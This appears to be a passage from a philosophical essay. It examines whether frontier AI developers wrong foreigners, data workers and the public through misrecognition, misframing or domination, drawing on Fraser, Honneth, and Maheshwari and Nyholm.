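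Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, 40 of them in the developer's own country and 960 abroad. A regulator that values each life saved at $10 million and counts everyone finds a benefit of $10 billion and requires the safeguard. If its rules limit the count to residents, it finds a benefit of $400 million and does not require it. The regulator reaches this second decision without weighing the 960 deaths abroad against the cost.

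One could defend the regulator by saying that a government may put its own citizens first, which is fairly convincing about help but much less so about harm. A mother doesn't insult the neighbours by feeding her own children, but she may not endanger their children to benefit her own.

Fraser classes this as misframing rather than misrecognition. She puts misframing under a third dimension of justice, political representation, which overlaps with procedural justice. Other theorists might disagree. Humphries (2021) argues that states owe respect to both citizens and non-citizens, and that this respect is largely a matter of people's social standing, not just of how others regard them. A rule that gives a foreigner's life no weight seems to deny him that standing. But if the regulator counted all 1,000 deaths and answered foreigners' objections, it is hard to see what complaint would remain.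 The farmer therefore has a strong complaint about being excluded, but only a weak case that misrecognition is a separate wrong.

The farmer's complaint about exclusion also depends on who is entitled to be included. In 2005 Fraser thought the most promising rule was the "all-affected principle", which gives everyone affected by a social structure or institution standing in relation to it. IHRB similarly proposes that companies treat people whose lives AI materially affects as "rights-holders". But Fraser's rule would also give nearly everyone standing over American interest rates. In a later lecture, *Disputing the Methods of Justice*, Fraser instead tests claims of misframing by an "all-subjected principle", which gives standing to people subject to the same structure of governance. Under this principle, the moderators, who had to apply the platform's rules all day, have a stronger claim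 than the farmer, whom no AI company governs. He would have to argue that he is subject to the international arrangements that leave each state to regulate the developers on its own territory.

Evidence that rules like the regulator's actually exist would make his case much stronger, including the part about recognition. A treaty that gave states without AI developers a hearing before risky training runs would address most of his complaint.

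### Everyone outside the laboratories

In 2018 people in Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," said a woman after one of the cars nearly hit her 10-year-old son. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that such tests can wrong people even if no car hits them, because their safety depends on decisions they cannot check. They call this domination, which means that one party can interfere with another's choices at will and with impunity, as even a kind slave owner can. In their view, domination affects people's standing as free individuals. *Imposing Risks* similarly argues that putting others at higher risk can create a morally defective relation with them.

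Self-driving cars use AI, but they are not frontier AI. Extending the argument to frontier AI is an application of general theory, and would go roughly as follows:

1. People who regard each other as equals do not put each other's lives at grave risk without a justification that the others can challenge.
2. Some developers impose a grave risk on the public without offering such a justification.
3. Those developers therefore treat the public as having lesser standing.

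Developers might dispute the second premise, since they publish safety reports and essays about why they build AI. These are justifications of a sort, but a reader who finds a mistake in one usually cannot make the company respond.

The argument would be just as strong if everyone shared the gains from AI equally, but its second premise would be false if people could object before training and get a proper answer. The complaint would then disappear. So the argument mostly explains why exclusion is wrong, and does not identify a separate wrong. It is still useful against the view that procedures matter only for their results.

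One objection is that the argument counts every unjustified risk as misrecognition, even a frisbee thrown too close to a pram. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that frisbee players may slightly dominate the people around them, but the benefits of letting people play often outweigh this. They concede a lot here, because an AI developer will say that the benefits of new cancer drugs outweigh its domination of the public. They deny that the eventual benefits of self-driving cars outweigh the residents' complaint, but they give no rule for distinguishing the cases.

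This objection has a better answer under the status model, which requires misrecognition to be part of an institutionalised pattern. A careless builder who drops a brick on someone breaks rules that protect passers-by, and he can be taken to court. If the law leaves an AI developer free to decide whether to expose people to risk and whether to tell them, the rules themselves fail to protect those people. Only the developer's case could therefore count as misrecognition, and the argument that it does weakens as governments pass laws like the one Australia plans.

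The other objection is that a wrong done to nearly everyone doesn't single out a subordinate group. A very large group can still be subordinate, since an absolute monarch may have millions of subjects. But those subjects rank below him in every part of life, whereas the farmer and an AI executive could share a train compartment as peers. The line also shouldn't be drawn between a developer's staff and everyone else, since the developer's receptionist bears the same risk as her neighbours and probably has no more say over training than they do. Those who do decide may consider the public less expert, which is generally true, without considering it less worthy.

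Maheshwari and Nyholm's argument does not require a subordinate group, because they think two drunk drivers can dominate each other. Whether such mutual domination is a failure of equality is disputed. Relational egalitarianism is the view that justice requires people to relate to each other as equals, and *Unjust equal relations* argues that some versions of it allow equal relations to be unjust while others do not. Someone who accepts a version that allows this could say that AI developers wrong everybody, including themselves. But that wrong would not be subordination, just as the chair who mocked every speaker at the hearing subordinated none of them.

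The public's claim is therefore weak as a claim of misrecognition, though much stronger as one of domination. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it is safe, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A demand for public agreement doesn't show that anyone ranks the public below anybody else. The quoted words also don't specify which public has to agree, so an American vote might satisfy them without changing the farmer's position. Better evidence of misrecognition would be a developer's standing policy of sending every outside objection to its publicity department and none to the people who decide on training.

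### What the identity model adds

The identity model asks how people's treatment has affected their relation to themselves, which changes some of the verdicts.

| Claimant | Status model | Identity model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents near data centres | Unproven | Unproven, but their feeling of going unheard counts for more |
| Workers who label data | Fairly strong | Strong as a demand for esteem; damage to self-esteem unproven |
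| People in states with no part in decisions | Weak, though strong as misframing | Weak |
| Everyone outside the laboratories | Weak, though stronger as domination | Weak |

Pidoux and colleagues chose Honneth's theory because data workers want others to acknowledge their skills, which is a demand for esteem. But the union's officers have university degrees, speak out in public and show little sign of doubting their own worth. Many data workers suffer serious psychological stress, but watching violent videos can traumatise even somebody who thinks highly of herself. To show the damage the identity model describes, researchers would need to ask labellers how they saw their own abilities before and after taking the job.

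The farmer in Malawi may never have heard of frontier AI, so decisions about it can hardly have changed how he sees himself. Someone who follows the subject closely might be affected. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that depending on another's will can undermine a person's self-respect and her sense of being the author of her own life. On the identity model, a developer could therefore wrong a person who worries about AI without wronging a neighbour who doesn't, although both face the same danger and neither has a say in it.
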